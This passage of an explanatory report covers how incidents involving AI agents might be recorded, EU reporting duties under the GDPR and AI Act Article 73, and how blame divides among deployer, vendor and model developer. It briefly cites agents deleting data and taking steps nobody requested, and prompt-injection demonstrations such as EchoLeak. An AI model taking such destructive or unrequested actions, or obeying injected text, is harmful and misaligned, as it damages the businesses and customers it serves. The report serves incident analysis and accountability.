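| Tools | Those available, those it called, and the details of each call |
| Authority | The agent's identity and tokens, and the chain of delegation back to whoever began it |
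| Other agents | The planned arrangement, the one that actually ran, and the messages between them |

Existing reporting forms are poorly suited to such incidents. A form for an ordinary AI system can often describe one input and one output, but an agent's failure may build up over dozens of steps. An agent also chooses its tools and sub-agents during the run, so the combination that caused the harm may never have existed in testing. Each part may have worked as intended, so a question about which component was faulty may have no obvious answer. For the same reason, the proposal records both what the agent could do and what it did. An agent that had permission to publish code by itself is a different case from one whose owner approved the publication.

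Detailed reports also create risks. An attacker might cause an incident to force a company to disclose confidential information, or design an attack that the standard form doesn't capture. To protect privacy, Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standard reports use broad categories instead of free text. But Wang and colleagues often failed to reproduce incidents because the reports lacked detail, and broad categories would make that problem worse. The proposal would vary the detail with the purpose, so that a court or an investigator sees more than the public. Nobody has yet settled which items should be compulsory.

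### Legal duties to report

The duties below come from European Union (EU) law, which also applies to many companies outside the EU that handle the data of people in the EU. Other countries and regulated industries have their own rules.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The company that decides why and how to use the data, known as the controller, must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. A firm that handles data on a controller's behalf, known as a processor, must tell the controller without undue delay.

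A self-employed person's account number is personal data, though a large supplier's usually isn't. If one of the dozen altered accounts belongs to a self-employed supplier and the team learns this at 9:45 on day 20, its deadline for reporting the breach is 9:45 on day 23, even if that is a Sunday. The GDPR lets the company supply details in stages, so while the replays are still running, it can already report which data the agent changed.

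These rules may change. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed a negotiating position on simplifying them, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Council's version would lengthen deadlines and revise which breaches companies must report, but Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) notes that no obligation has changed yet. The EU institutions will negotiate next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The 72-hour limit therefore still applied in early December 2026. The European Data Protection Board has adopted a common template for breach notices, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts common data breach notification template for GDPR compliance*.

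Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, meaning those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers normally have up to 15 days to report an incident, and less for the most serious cases. According to National Law Review, high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Comparing invoices isn't among these uses, but screening job applicants probably is.

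Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, as Pustozerova and colleagues note, but an amendment in July postponed most of the related rules. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Section 1 contains the test for whether a system is high-risk, so it is unclear how much Article 73 can require before those dates. The postponed sections also include the duty to keep logs for at least six months and the duty of businesses that use a high-risk system to report serious incidents to its provider.

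Contracts can require more than either law. A customer may insist on notice within 24 hours of any security incident, whether or not it involves personal data. The company should look up these deadlines before an incident, because they may differ for each customer.

Many of the best-known agent failures would trigger neither law. The table assumes that EU law covers each business.

| Incident | GDPR notice | AI Act, Article 73 | Contractual notice |
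|---|---|---|---|
| Drift token thefts | Likely, since business contacts are personal data | No | Likely |
| PocketOS deletion | Likely, since customers lost access to bookings | No | Likely |
| Kiro's deletion at Amazon | No sign of personal data | No | Only if the contract covers such outages |
| Theft from the Grok-linked wallet | Probably not | No | Depends on the wallet's terms |
| EchoLeak and ForcedLeak demonstrations | No, since no customer data is known to have leaked | No | Depends on the contract |
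| Dormant agent with an open webhook that nobody used | No | No | Rarely |
| Blocked attempt to change a bank account | No | No | Rarely |

None of the three duties would normally cover the last two, and they might not cover the wallet theft or the Kiro deletion either. Article 73 applies only when there has been harm, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, so it doesn't cover a compromised agent that hasn't yet caused any. A regulator who relied on compulsory reports would therefore learn little about near-misses. Companies can report them voluntarily, as the US agencies' October practices suggest.

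### Who is responsible

The business that deploys an agent chooses its task and permissions, the software vendor builds the harness and sets the defaults, and the model developer trains the model. All three can contribute to one failure, as they did at PocketOS, where the hosting provider also played a part.

Data protection law is clearest about who must report a breach. The business deploying the agent is usually the controller, so it has to notify the authority even when a vendor's mistake caused the breach. It may then try to recover its losses from the vendor, but the contract often limits the vendor's liability.

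The AI Act assigns duties by role, and one company can have several roles. A business that builds an agent on another company's model and uses it under its own name can be both the agent's provider and its user. Its human resources department could therefore take on a provider's duties by building a recruitment agent. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, according to Pustozerova and colleagues. The AI Office also supervises some systems whose developer made the underlying model. But the amendment on EUR-Lex leaves a separate business that only uses such a system under national supervision, so two authorities may have an interest in the same incident.

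It is still unclear who should pay when a model takes a step nobody requested, using a permission the business should have removed. The reconstructions by Wang and colleagues give some support to holding the deploying business and the vendor mainly responsible. Differences between the incidents' tasks and environments explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. But the models differed much more in how they handled text from untrusted sources. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no harm in 138 sessions of that kind, while DeepSeek's model did harm in 28% of its sessions. A business that chose the weaker model for such work would share the blame with the model's developer, and a court would have to decide how to divide it.

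The evidence is also divided between the companies. The business has its own records, the vendor may hold the only full log of what the agent read, and the model developer knows which version of the model was running. A business that wants to prove its case later needs a contract that gives it access to the vendor's logs and requires the vendor to keep them long enough and to announce model changes.
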